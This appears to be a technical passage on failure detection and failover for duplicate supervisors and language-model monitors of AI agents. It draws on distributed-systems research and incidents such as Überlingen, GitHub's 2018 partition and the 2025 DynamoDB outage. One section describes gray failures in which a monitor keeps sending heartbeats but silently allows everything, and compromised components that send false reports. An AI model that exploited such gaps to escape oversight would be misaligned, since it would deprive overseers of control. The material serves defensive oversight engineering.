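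Suspicion timeouts can also cause false alarms when the suspect is healthy but the machine that suspects it is slow. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) traced many false alarms to this cause while supporting users of Consul, a widely used tool built on SWIM. An overloaded member receives a refutation but does not process it before its own timer expires, so it tells the group that a healthy machine has failed. In a test with 100 virtual machines, a single overloaded machine caused some false alarms, and four were enough to cause hundreds in which a healthy member reported another healthy member as failed.

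Lifeguard is a set of three changes to SWIM that let a member allow for its own slowness:

- Each member keeps a score from 0 to 8. A failed ping, a suspicion that it had to refute or a missing reply from a helper adds one, and a successful ping subtracts one. As the score rises, the member waits longer for replies, from 0.5 seconds up to 4.5.
- A new suspicion starts with a long timeout, which shrinks as other members independently report the same suspicion. In a group of 128 with the most cautious settings tested, it starts at about 63 seconds and falls to about 37, 21 and then 10.5 seconds after one, two and three such reports. A slow member that processes no reports keeps the long timeout.
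- Any member that pings a suspect tells it about the suspicion in the same message, so that it can refute it sooner.

Dadgar and colleagues tested these changes with 128 copies of Consul's software on one large machine. They blocked the messages of up to 32 copies at a time, for between a fraction of a second and 33 seconds. The table gives the total false alarms about copies they had not blocked, across all runs at the most cautious settings.

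| Configuration | All false alarms | False alarms raised by healthy copies |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| With adjusted ping times | 229,574 | 436 |
| With adjusted suspicion timeouts | 10,174 | 89 |
| With early notice to the suspect | 318,935 | 591 |
| All three (Lifeguard) | 5,193 | 25 |

Both counts fell by more than 98 per cent. The median detection time barely changed, from 12.44 to 12.45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile rose from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds. With more aggressive settings, Dadgar and colleagues cut the median by about 45 per cent and still had 68 per cent fewer false alarms from healthy copies than SWIM.

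For a pair of supervisors, the counting method matters as much as the size of the reduction, because the experiment recorded a correct detection whenever the group declared a blocked copy dead, even though that copy was still running and would resume. The median time until another member declared such a copy dead was 12.45 seconds. Lifeguard therefore protects healthy machines from being wrongly declared dead by slow ones, but it does not stop B from taking over from a supervisor that has paused and will resume.

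A pair also has no other members to confirm B's suspicion that A has failed, though B can still check whether the fault is its own. If B's host pauses B for five seconds, B resumes with an expired timer and several unread heartbeats from A. B should read those messages before acting on the timer, and wait another interval if its clock shows that it was just paused.

### Why language-model monitors are harder to time

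Sending a heartbeat takes a program almost no work and hardly varies in time, while a monitor built on a large language model takes much longer to return a verdict, and that time varies much more. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a paragraph of reasoning takes longer than a bare "allow". The monitor may read a one-line command in one case and an hour of the agent's activity in the next. If another company hosts the model, the request may also wait behind other customers' requests.

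The provider can also refuse requests. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting the state of AI agents, lists "rate-limited" and "quota-exhausted" as separate health states. They apply when an agent's own process is healthy but its provider has temporarily blocked its requests or it has used up its budget. Restarting such a monitor, or replacing it with a copy on the same account, would not help.

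A language-model monitor needs two separate timers. Heartbeats with a timeout of a few seconds show whether the monitor's process is running, and a deadline on each verdict shows whether the process has answered a particular request. If the deadline passes, the gateway has to handle that one action without a verdict, but the missed deadline is only weak evidence about whether the monitor is still running.

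Suppose a monitor inspects 10,000 actions a day and the gateway sets a deadline that 99.9 per cent of verdicts meet. About ten verdicts a day will be late, and if each caused a failover, the system would replace a working monitor ten times a day. Late verdicts, like lost heartbeats, cluster, so requiring three in a row before a failover prevents fewer false alarms than it would if delays were independent, when three in a row would occur only about once in 270 years. When the provider is busy, most requests are slow, and a backup monitor that uses the same provider is slow as well. The gateway may prolong the delay if it repeats every late request.

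To choose the deadline, designers need to measure the slowest verdicts, because an average hides them. A sample of 1,000 verdicts contains only about one beyond the 99.9th percentile, which is far too few to estimate that percentile. Tests should also use inputs of realistic length at busy times. Limiting the length of the monitor's answer removes one source of variation. If a model takes two seconds to read an input and 0.02 seconds per token to answer, a limit of 500 tokens keeps the verdict within 12 seconds, excluding time spent in a queue.

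### The 2.5-interval rule

The Agent Status Protocol, published in October 2026 as version 0.1, applies heartbeats to AI agents and to the components that watch them. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds. Any other message the agent sends about itself also counts as a heartbeat. If a status server receives nothing from an agent for 2.5 intervals, it must mark that agent as unreachable. Gosmar and colleagues chose this multiple to tolerate one lost heartbeat plus some variation in network delay. Operators may change the multiple, but not to less than 2.

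With a ten-second heartbeat interval, the limit is 25 seconds. If one heartbeat goes missing, the next should arrive 20 seconds after the last one received, which leaves five seconds for delays. If two go missing in a row, the server marks a working agent as unreachable. If each heartbeat independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost, this would happen about once in 116 days for one agent and once in three hours across 1,000 agents. A crash takes between 15 and 25 seconds to detect.

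The two supervisors that use one-second heartbeats and a three-miss limit detect a crash much faster and have far fewer false alarms from independent losses. But the monthly five-second stall, which makes B take over every time, would not trigger the 25-second limit. Sending a heartbeat every second and keeping the 25-second limit would tolerate both the stall and 24 consecutive losses, but would generate ten times the traffic.

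False alarms are tolerable under the draft's rule because they are easy to reverse. When an agent marked unreachable sends any message, the server restores that agent's state. The rule suits a status display better than failover, and a designer who uses it to trigger failover should instead choose the multiple from recorded gaps between messages.

### Monitors that are alive but no longer inspect anything

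All the timeouts so far detect a monitor that has stopped sending heartbeats, but a monitor can also fail while still sending them. In a gray failure, a component passes its health checks but no longer does its job properly. If a monitor fails this way, the backup stays passive because heartbeats still arrive, and the agent may run without real oversight for as long as they continue.

Many programs send heartbeats from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main work. If the main work blocks, the thread keeps sending heartbeats, which is often how gray failure begins. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop. But if a language-model monitor's loop stops while it waits for the model, it sends no heartbeats, and a slow verdict looks like a crash. To avoid this, the loop has to keep running while the request is pending.

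The draft also recommends including a progress counter in each heartbeat, which the agent raises whenever it completes a step such as a model call. If the agent has work in progress and the counter stays the same for longer than a declared time, the server marks the agent as stalled, unless the agent is waiting for a person's approval or for another agent. The permitted time should differ between agents and, where useful, between types of task, because some tasks take much longer than others. Callers can also report each request that timed out, which a monitor's heartbeats would not reveal.

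A rising counter shows that the monitor is active, but not that it is inspecting anything. For example, an update might change the format of the agent's commands so that the monitor's software passes empty text to the model, which finds nothing wrong and returns "allow". Or a programmer might have written the monitor to return "allow" whenever the model provider reports an error, and the monitor's password for that provider might expire. In both cases the heartbeats arrive, the counter rises and the verdicts come on time, perhaps faster than usual. These are plausible faults, not documented incidents. A compromised component is even harder to detect, and Gosmar and colleagues accept that it can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely.

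The remedy is an end-to-end probe, in which the operator regularly sends a known test case along the same path as real actions and compares the verdict with the correct one. The tests should include harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because a monitor that blocks everything would pass a test of only harmful actions. The draft standard's optional probe is not enough, because it is a simple request to the monitor's web address, and a success code in reply shows only that the process is running.

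The gateway must be able to identify these probes, so that it never executes a harmful one that the monitor wrongly allows. The monitor must not be able to distinguish them from real actions, or it could pass the probes and fail on real actions. The operator should also vary the probes, since software between the gateway and the model might return a stored verdict without running the model.

Even a healthy language model makes mistakes, so one wrong verdict doesn't prove a fault. Suppose a healthy monitor blocks 95 per cent of the harmful test cases and the operator sends one every minute. If three wrong verdicts in a row raise an alarm, and the mistakes are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 5.6 days. With easier cases that a healthy monitor blocks 99.9 per cent of the time, the operator can set the alarm to two wrong verdicts in a row, and a false alarm occurs about once in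 1.9 years. The operator then needs only about two minutes to detect a monitor that allows everything. Easy cases will not reveal a monitor that has become slightly worse, so the operator also needs harder cases, judged over hundreds of verdicts rather than two or three.

The backup needs the same tests while it waits. Its heartbeats show that its process is running, but they don't reveal an expired password or an outdated copy of the rules, which would make it fail when it takes over. If the primary and the backup both fail the same probe, switching to the backup won't help. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that a coordinator respond to a gap in monitoring by restricting the affected agents' permissions until the monitor is working again.

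## What happens when two controllers are active

A false suspicion does no damage until the backup acts on it. The amount of damage then depends on which commands the two controllers send and on the age of the records those commands are based on.

### A five-second stall, step by step

Suppose supervisors A and B watch the agent that issues customer refunds, and A copies its record of the agent to B every ten seconds. The table shows a hypothetical case of the five-second stall, with times measured from A's last heartbeat.

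| Seconds | Event | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A sends a heartbeat. B received its latest copy of A's record four seconds ago. | Running |
| 0.2 | The agent proposes 40 refunds of €200 each. A pauses it, records the reason and asks a member of staff to review the batch. | Paused |
| 0.5 | The stall begins, before A has copied the new entry to B. | Paused |
| 3.1 | B counts the third missed heartbeat and becomes primary. In B's record, the agent is running and nothing awaits review. | Paused |
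| 3.2 | B finds the agent paused for no recorded reason, treats the pause as left over from a crash and resumes the agent. | Paying ten refunds a second |
| 5.5 | The stall ends. A's program continues with its next instruction, and its record still lists A as primary. | Paying refunds |
| 5.6 | A finds the agent running, although its record says "paused", and pauses it again. | Paused |
| 5.8 | B finds the agent paused for no recorded reason and resumes it again. | Paying refunds |

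Before A pauses the agent again, the agent pays 24 refunds, worth €4,800, that nobody reviewed. The supervisors then keep reversing each other's orders, and the agent pays the other 16 refunds between pauses.

B's first "resume" was wrong because B's copy of A's record was older than the pause. The error did not depend on both controllers being active, since A was silent at the time and B would have sent the same command if A had crashed instead of stalling. A could copy its record more often, or wait for B to confirm each entry before acting on it. Waiting prevents B's record from missing a pause that A has acted on, but a slow or dead B then delays every pause.

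The dual primary begins at 5.5 seconds. Besides contradicting B, A may now send outdated commands, because a stalled program gets no sign that time has passed. If A had stalled just before approving a refund, it would have sent the approval at 5.5 seconds, regardless of what B had ordered in the meantime. A could check that it is still primary before each command, but it could also stall between the check and the command.

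A's new heartbeats show B that A is running, but they do not determine which of the two should yield. Designers can add a rule that A yields as soon as it receives a message that B has taken over. A still keeps acting until that message arrives. Delivery takes milliseconds on a working network and much longer during a partition.

### Commands that conflict or take effect twice

An operation such as "stop" is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Other commands can have an additional effect when repeated.

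| Command | Both controllers send it | The other controller orders the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | Same effect as one | Work halts and restarts, perhaps halfway through a task |
| Resume | Same effect as one | A pause ends while the reason for it remains |
| Approve one action | The action may happen twice | One approval may be enough, so a refusal has no effect |
| Allow spending up to a limit | The two limits may add up | The agent may keep spending under the allowance that remains |
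| Set a value, such as "valve to 40 per cent" | Same effect as one | The equipment swings between two values |
| Change a value, such as "open 10 per cent further" | The change doubles | The changes cancel out, and neither controller's record matches the equipment |

Problems with spending limits are easy to overlook because each controller can follow its own rule. If A and B each allow €1,000 an hour and count only the payments they approved themselves, the agent can spend €2,000. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar fault in Apache Ignite, a system for storing data across many machines. Ignite has a shared counter that limits how many programs may use a resource at once. During a partition, the machines on each side treated the others as crashed and kept using the counter separately, so the combined count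 could be wrong.

Designers can make some of these commands safe to repeat. If every refund request carries a unique number, the payment service can record which numbers it has paid and ignore repeats. The number must come from the agent's original request, because if two supervisors each generated their own, the refund would be paid twice. Commands to equipment can likewise give the final setting instead of the change. These measures handle duplicate commands but not contradictory ones. They fit the advice in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on a safety-engineering site at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe and recommends removing hazards and unnecessary complexity instead.

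### Letting the most restrictive command win

The gateway can handle contradictions by keeping each supervisor's latest order and applying the stricter of the two. "Stop" outranks "pause", which outranks "resume". In the refund example, A's pause would stay in force despite B's "resume", and no money would leave before the review. A false takeover would cause some idle time at most.

The drawback is that if A really has crashed, B cannot lift A's pause, so the agent stays idle until a person cancels it. Letting B cancel a crashed supervisor's orders would require B to know that A has crashed, and B cannot be sure of that from A's silence. The rule therefore suits systems in which someone can clear a pause soon enough. It also lets either supervisor halt the agent alone. If each wrongly pauses the agent once a month, the agent is halted about twice a month. An attacker who controls either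 supervisor can halt it at will.

The rule also works only for orders that remain in force, such as a pause. An approval takes effect at once, so if B approves a refund at 3.2 seconds, the gateway has already paid it by 5.6 seconds, when A would have refused it. The gateway would have to wait for both verdicts to compare them, and then a crash of either supervisor would block every refund.

Finally, the rule assumes that one of the commands is the safest. For a chatbot, that is nearly always "stop". For a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, stopping may be the most dangerous choice. The cautious choice for the valve is to close it further if it lets fuel into a boiler, but to open it further if it releases steam. Designers can rank the commands for each situation, but two controllers with different records may disagree about which situation they are in.

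### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so pilots who receive contradictory orders have no neutral option. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its advice between aircraft, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

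BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 43 seconds:

- At 21:34:49, the controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's pilots pushed its nose down, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed.
- At 21:35:03, the controller repeated his order to the Tupolev.
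- At 21:35:19, the Boeing crew reported their descent by radio. The controller did not notice, because other transmissions overlapped with the message.
- At 21:35:24, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster.
- At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Neither order was more restrictive. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses the collision as an example of poor coordination between controllers. She argues that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller.

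The controller was working alone at two workstations and had no automatic way to learn what TCAS had ordered. BFU also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It recommended that pilots follow TCAS advice unless doing so is too dangerous, even if a contrary instruction from the ground comes before, during or after that advice. With this rule, the controller and TCAS do not have to communicate, because the crew knows which one takes precedence.

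Both authorities were supposed to be active, and nobody had declared either one dead. The collision is therefore evidence about conflicting commands, not false failover.

Leveson uses the term "overlap area" for a process that two controllers influence, and each controller needs an accurate and consistent picture of it. She cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where several groups worked on the same thing, although such areas made up only a small part of the total.

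Two controllers can also leave a gap if each assumes the other is responsible. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. A surveillance officer on the radar aircraft that was supposed to prevent this thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area to the north thought the surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there too. Two supervisors could similarly leave an agent unsupervised after a false takeover, if each learns that the other is running and steps down.

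### A 43-second partition at GitHub

In the refund example, the first loss came from an outdated record. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* describes a larger version of this problem from 2018. GitHub hosts software projects and stores information about them in databases. Each database has a primary server that accepts changes, called writes. A program called Orchestrator runs in several places, and a majority of its copies decides which server is primary.

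On 21 October, maintenance on optical equipment cut GitHub's main East Coast data centre off from its network hub for 43 seconds. Orchestrator's copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other. They formed a majority and began moving the primary role to West Coast databases, although the East Coast databases had not failed.

When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately began sending writes to the West Coast. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest groups of servers. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back to the East Coast.

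GitHub's account shows that the data diverged, but not that two primaries accepted writes at the same time. GitHub reports that the West Coast received application writes after the connection returned, and does not report any time when both coasts accepted them. Copies of a database can diverge without such an overlap if the new primary starts before it has received the old one's last changes.

By the time engineers understood the situation, the West Coast had taken in more than 30 minutes of new data. They decided to keep that data, although sending each write across the country was too slow for many East Coast applications. They then spent hours restoring databases from backups and worked through a backlog of more than five million notifications to other services. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the partition.

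GitHub lost no user data, but staff had to examine the stranded writes and ask some users what to do with theirs. Engineers can compare two databases line by line. An AI agent's actions can be harder to repair because some of them, such as sending an email that a customer has already read, cannot be undone.

Orchestrator had behaved as configured. GitHub's planned changes included configuring Orchestrator not to move the primary role between regions.

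### A late command and a false alarm at AWS

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began when a command arrived too late. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

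A component called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, work independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. On 19 October 2025, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and started work, but unusually long delays held it up.
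2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

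The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours.

This was a duplicate-controller fault. Like A when it resumes after a stall, the delayed Enactor sent a command based on an old decision. But no failure detector had made a mistake, because AWS ran all three Enactors at the same time on purpose. AWS had protected each update with a transaction, which kept the update consistent even if several Enactors attempted it at once, but did not prevent an old plan from replacing a new one. Comparing the plans' ages within every update would have prevented that, and fencing applies the same idea to controllers.

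The false alarm came several hours later. AWS manages the physical servers behind its rented virtual machines with leases, which expire unless a management system renews them. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage, and servers without one could not accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed new leases that requests timed out before the management system could finish them. Engineers fixed this by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings had built up, and new machines started before their settings arrived.

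Some of these new machines belonged to the system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many computers. The checks sometimes failed even though the load balancers and the computers behind them were healthy. The system repeatedly removed healthy machines from service and returned them when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

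The load-balancer problem involved false suspicion but no duplicate controllers. In response, AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Designers of AI oversight could similarly limit how often supervisors may replace each other, so that a faulty detector cannot cause repeated takeovers. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the first fault.

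### What partitions did to 25 systems

Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 failures that network partitions had caused in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems, message queues and job schedulers. Of these, 88 came from public bug trackers, 16 from reports by the testing project Jepsen, and 32 from tests with their own tool, NEAT, which cuts chosen network links while test programs use a system. They left out minor bugs and any failure that an ordinary crash could also trigger. The percentages therefore describe what goes wrong in serious cases, not how often a partition causes one.

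About 80 per cent of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for instance by losing data. (The paper's counts for each system add up to 104 of 136, or 76 per cent.) In 90 per cent, the user received no error or warning, and in 21 per cent the damage remained after the network recovered.

Leader election, the process that chooses a primary, played a part in 54 of the failures (39.7 per cent). The old leader and the new one were active at the same time in 31 of those, making this the most common flaw. In others, the system chose a leader with incomplete data, or a machine voted for two candidates. In two cases, the rules for choosing a leader conflicted. In MongoDB, a database, one machine could reject every other candidate because it had priority, while another rejected them all because it had the latest data, which left no leader.

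About 29 per cent of the failures came from partial partitions, in which two groups of machines cannot reach each other but a third group can reach both. This is the most dangerous kind of partition for supervisors A and B, because a fault that cuts only the link between them leaves both able to command the agent. If a fault instead cuts B off from both A and the agent, B may take over, but its commands will not reach the agent.

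Partial partitions had similar effects in existing systems. In MapReduce, which divides large computations among many machines, a manager lost contact with the program in charge of a job and started a replacement. The original was still working, so the job ran twice and the client received two results. In MongoDB, two database servers that could not reach each other kept replacing each other as leader. Each took over after three missed heartbeats, and a third machine that could reach both signaled the other to step down. The database served no requests during these elections, which continued until the network recovered. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues) later found catastrophic failures from partial partitions in 12 systems. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022), which extended the study to 13 systems,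 traced the failures mainly to design flaws.

Letting users reach only one side of a partition, as many designers do, does not always prevent such damage. Of the failures that Alquraan and colleagues studied, 64 per cent needed user access to only one side or no access at all, because the systems' own background work was enough to cause them. An old leader can also fail to step down properly. In RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, an old leader that was ordered to become a follower started its follower routine without stopping its leader routine, and the whole system hung.

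Most of these faults are easy to reproduce. Three machines are enough to reproduce 83 per cent of them, and tests that deliberately cut network links can reveal 93 per cent. A team that runs duplicate supervisors can therefore cut the link between them in a test environment, leave both connected to the agent and record every command the agent obeys.

Fifteen of the 25 systems chose a leader by majority vote. A vote can produce a single winner, but the old leader may not receive the result. In the databases MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, an isolated leader could no longer change the data but kept answering queries from its own outdated copy.

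## Majorities and third-party witnesses: deciding who is primary

A backup that takes over on its own suspicion causes a dual primary whenever the suspicion is wrong. Voting reduces this risk, because the backup must first win votes from more than half of a fixed group of machines. A vote decides which supervisor should be in charge, but it does not stop the old one. Voting also does not help when the group has only two machines, and many industrial plants run their controllers in pairs. ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, and Mälardalen University in Sweden have tried to solve this by letting a network switch break the tie.

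### Why two majorities always overlap

Any two majorities of the same *n* voters share at least one voter. Each contains more than *n*/2 voters, so if they had no member in common, together they would contain more than *n* different voters, which is impossible. With five voters, for example, two groups of three would need six different members to avoid an overlap.

If each voter supports only one candidate in an election, two candidates cannot both win, because any two majorities share at least one voter. Engineers call a set of voters large enough to guarantee this overlap a quorum.

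The argument depends on two conditions. First, every machine must calculate the majority from the same fixed *n*. If each side of a network partition counted only the voters it could reach, both sides would find a majority. Second, a voter must write its vote to disk before sending it, or it could crash, restart and vote again for a different candidate.

The table shows how many failed voters a group can tolerate, and how often a majority is running if each voter works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent.

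| Voters | Majority | Failures tolerated | Majority running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 98.01% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.97% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.94% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 99.999% |

A majority of two controllers requires both, so a voting pair stops whenever either one fails, and therefore stops more often than a single controller would. Johansson and colleagues conclude that voting between two controllers is meaningless as redundancy.

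A third voter solves this. It can be a witness, a small, cheap machine that only helps decide between the two supervisors. With A, B and a witness, any two of the three form a majority.

### Numbered terms in Raft

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, a 2014 paper by Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, introduced Raft, a widely used protocol. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each of which begins with an election. Term numbers are an example of epochs, which are numbers that rise each time authority changes hands.

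Suppose three supervisors, A, B and C, run Raft, and A is the leader in term 7. If A stalls, the following happens:

1. B receives no heartbeat before its timeout expires. It raises its own term to 8, votes for itself, saves both facts to disk and asks A and C for their votes.
2. C has not voted in term 8. It raises its term to 8, saves its vote for B and replies. B now has two votes out of three and becomes the leader for term 8.
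3. A resumes and sends a heartbeat marked with term 7. B and C reject it, because 7 is lower than 8, and include the number 8 in their replies.
4. A raises its term to 8 and becomes a follower.

If B and C both stood for election in term 8, each would vote for itself. With A silent, neither would win, and a new term would begin. A term can therefore pass without a leader, but it can never have two. Each server picks its timeout at random from a range to make such ties rare.

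Raft also uses the overlap between majorities to protect records. The leader treats an entry as final, or committed, only after a majority has stored it. Voters refuse any candidate whose records are less up to date than their own. A candidate that lacks a committed entry cannot win, because every majority includes at least one voter that has the entry.

This would have prevented the first mistake in the refund example, where B resumed the agent because A had not yet copied the pause to B. Under Raft, A would send the pause to B and C and treat it as recorded once one of them had stored it. If only C had stored it when A stalled, C would not vote for B but could win the election itself and copy the pause to B. A would have to wait for only one reply before relying on the record, so a single slow supervisor would not delay it.

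### A deposed leader that still acts

Raft guarantees at most one leader per term, which is weaker than one leader at a time. Between steps 2 and 3, B leads term 8 while A still records itself as leader of term 7. If the network cuts A off from both B and C, no rejection reaches A, and the overlap can last as long as the partition.

This does little harm to the records that Raft itself stores, because A cannot commit new entries without a majority. Ongaro and Ousterhout also require a leader to exchange heartbeats with a majority before it answers a query, which prevents the outdated answers that isolated leaders gave in databases such as MongoDB.

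Commands to an outside system have no such protection. If A sends "resume" directly to the agent, the agent obeys without checking whether a majority still supports A.

The Kubernetes leader-election library has this limitation. Kubernetes starts and restarts programs across many machines, and it keeps its configuration in etcd, a database that uses Raft (Johansson, 2025, doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Spatial Redundancy in Industrial Controller Architectures*). The library lets several copies of a program choose one to be active. A copy becomes leader by writing its name into a shared record and must keep renewing that entry. If the record goes unchanged for long enough, another copy may replace the name with its own.

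Because etcd keeps its data consistent, the record names only one leader at a time. But according to the library's documentation, the library does not guarantee that only one copy acts as leader. A copy that stalls just after a renewal, like A in the refund example, may resume and send a command before it checks the record again.

A design can keep a deposed leader's commands from taking effect by putting every command to a vote. If the leader proposes "resume", for example, the gateway executes it only after a majority has stored it, and a deposed leader cannot gather that majority. But each command then needs an extra exchange of messages, and nobody can stop the agent while a majority is out of reach. The usual alternative is fencing, in which the gateway rejects any command with an outdated epoch.

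### Pairs and tie-breakers in industrial plants

Johansson knows of no redundant industrial controllers that synchronize using a protocol like Raft, and points out that smaller plants may be able to afford only two machines.

Manufacturers have instead relied mainly on direct links between the two controllers. Citing the product manuals, Johansson and colleagues report in their 2024 verification paper that Siemens's S7-1500R/H controllers disable redundancy when one link fails, while Emerson's PACSystems RX3i continues on the other link.

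Witnesses are already used one level higher, in the servers from which operators monitor and control a plant. Microsoft's Windows Failover Cluster can use a shared disk or a cloud service to break a tie between two equal groups of servers. According to Johansson, Emerson's DeltaV control system uses this product.

Some election methods don't require a majority. In the Bully algorithm, which Hector Garcia-Molina published in 1982, the running machine with the highest number becomes leader. Stoller (1997) describes it as a classic solution for synchronous systems in which machines fail only by crashing. A network partition violates that assumption, and each group of machines then elects its own leader. *Heartbeat Bully* (2020), by Johansson, Rågberger and colleagues, describes the ABB group's adaptation of the method for industrial controllers. In 2023 Johansson and colleagues listed one leader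 per partition as a drawback of the Bully algorithm and its variants, and proposed a method that gives up availability to avoid this.

### A network switch as the witness

Network Reference Point failure detection needs no extra machine because it uses a managed switch, which most plants already have between their controllers. A managed switch is a network device with its own address that can answer a ping, a short message that checks whether a device is reachable.

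Two independent networks connect the primary and the backup. On each network, each controller nominates one switch, normally the nearest one, as a candidate witness. The primary picks one candidate and includes its address in every heartbeat, so both controllers use the same witness. The table shows the main rules.

| Controller | Observation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Heartbeats arrive on both networks | Stays passive |
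| Backup | Heartbeats stop on one network | Pings the witness and, if it gets no reply, asks the primary to choose another |
| Backup | Heartbeats stop on both networks at different times | Pings the witness and takes over only if it gets a reply |
| Backup | Heartbeats stop on both networks at almost the same moment | Takes over without a ping (optional shortcut) |
| Primary | The witness replies | Continues |
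| Primary | The witness does not reply and a backup is present | Proposes another witness, and steps down if there is none or the backup does not agree in time |
| Primary | The witness does not reply and no backup is present | Continues |

If the network splits, the witness ends up on one side. If it is on the backup's side, the backup gets a reply from it and takes over, while the primary gets none and steps down. If it is on the primary's side, the backup gets no reply and stays passive.

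For this to work, the witness must not fail together with a controller. A switch built into a controller's housing would be a poor witness, because one broken power supply could disable both and leave the surviving controller without a reply.

The last row of the table prevents a lone primary from shutting itself down when no other controller could replace it. But if a backup is running and the primary has not detected it, the backup might take over while the primary continues. A controller therefore counts as a backup only once it finds its own address in the primary's heartbeats.

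Changing the witness is also risky, because both controllers could become primary if they used different switches. When the primary proposes a new witness, the backup can accept, but it cannot confirm that its reply has arrived. It starts using the new switch only after it receives a heartbeat containing the new address. Until then, it is not allowed to take over based on a ping to either switch. If two heartbeat cycles pass without the new address, it returns to the old switch.

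The shortcut for simultaneous timeouts exists because ordinary network switches do not guarantee how quickly they answer a ping, and a plant that must change controllers within a fixed time cannot wait indefinitely for the reply.

### Cutting the links in a test network

Johansson and colleagues compared the method with ordinary heartbeats on two small computers and four switches, two on each network. A third computer simulated a sensor by producing a sine wave, updated 100 times a second. The active controller copied the wave to a fourth computer, which represented the equipment. If a controller received no input for three five-millisecond cycles, it sent zeros instead.

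They first broke one network completely and then added one of three faults on the other.

| Second fault | Ordinary heartbeats | With the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut that leaves the witness on the primary's side | Both controllers active, and zeros from the backup distort the wave | Primary continues, wave correct |
| Cut that leaves the witness on the backup's side | Both active with the same input, and the wave is slightly distorted | Primary steps down, backup takes over, wave correct |
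| Failure of the witness itself | Both active, and zeros distort the wave | Neither active, and the output stays at its last value |

In the second case, both controllers ran the same program on the same sensor readings, and their outputs still differed visibly.

The extra ping added almost no delay because the switches usually replied in less than a millisecond. With a heartbeat every five milliseconds and a takeover after two missed heartbeats, Johansson and colleagues measured no difference in the gap between outputs when the primary crashed.

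They also calculated how likely each design was to fail within ten years. They assumed that a switch runs for 75 years on average before it breaks and that a repair takes a week. If each network has one switch, a given switch has a 1 − e^(−10/75), or 12.5 per cent, chance of breaking within ten years, and the switch on the other network has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of breaking during the week of repair. Multiplying the two gives 0.0032 per cent, which is the probability of a dual primary with ordinary heartbeats and almost exactly the probability of no primary with the witness.

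With three switches per network, the first figure rises to 33 per cent. Ordinary heartbeats then produce a dual primary if any of the three switches on the other network breaks during the repair, which has a probability of 0.025 per cent. With the witness, the pair loses its primary only if the witness breaks, which has a probability of 0.0085 per cent.

The advantage therefore depends on the layout. With one switch per network, the witness only replaces contradictory commands with missing ones, although a plant's operators may still prefer that. The calculation covers only broken equipment, not brief message losses, overloaded controllers or configuration errors, which are probably far more common than two switches failing in the same week.

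### Eight scenarios, three dual primaries

Tests with lasting cuts cannot show what happens when messages are lost only for a moment, so in 2024 Johansson and colleagues checked the method with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They modelled two controllers and six switches in Timed Rebeca, a language for components that exchange messages. They used a tool called Afra to search for any state in which both controllers were primary.

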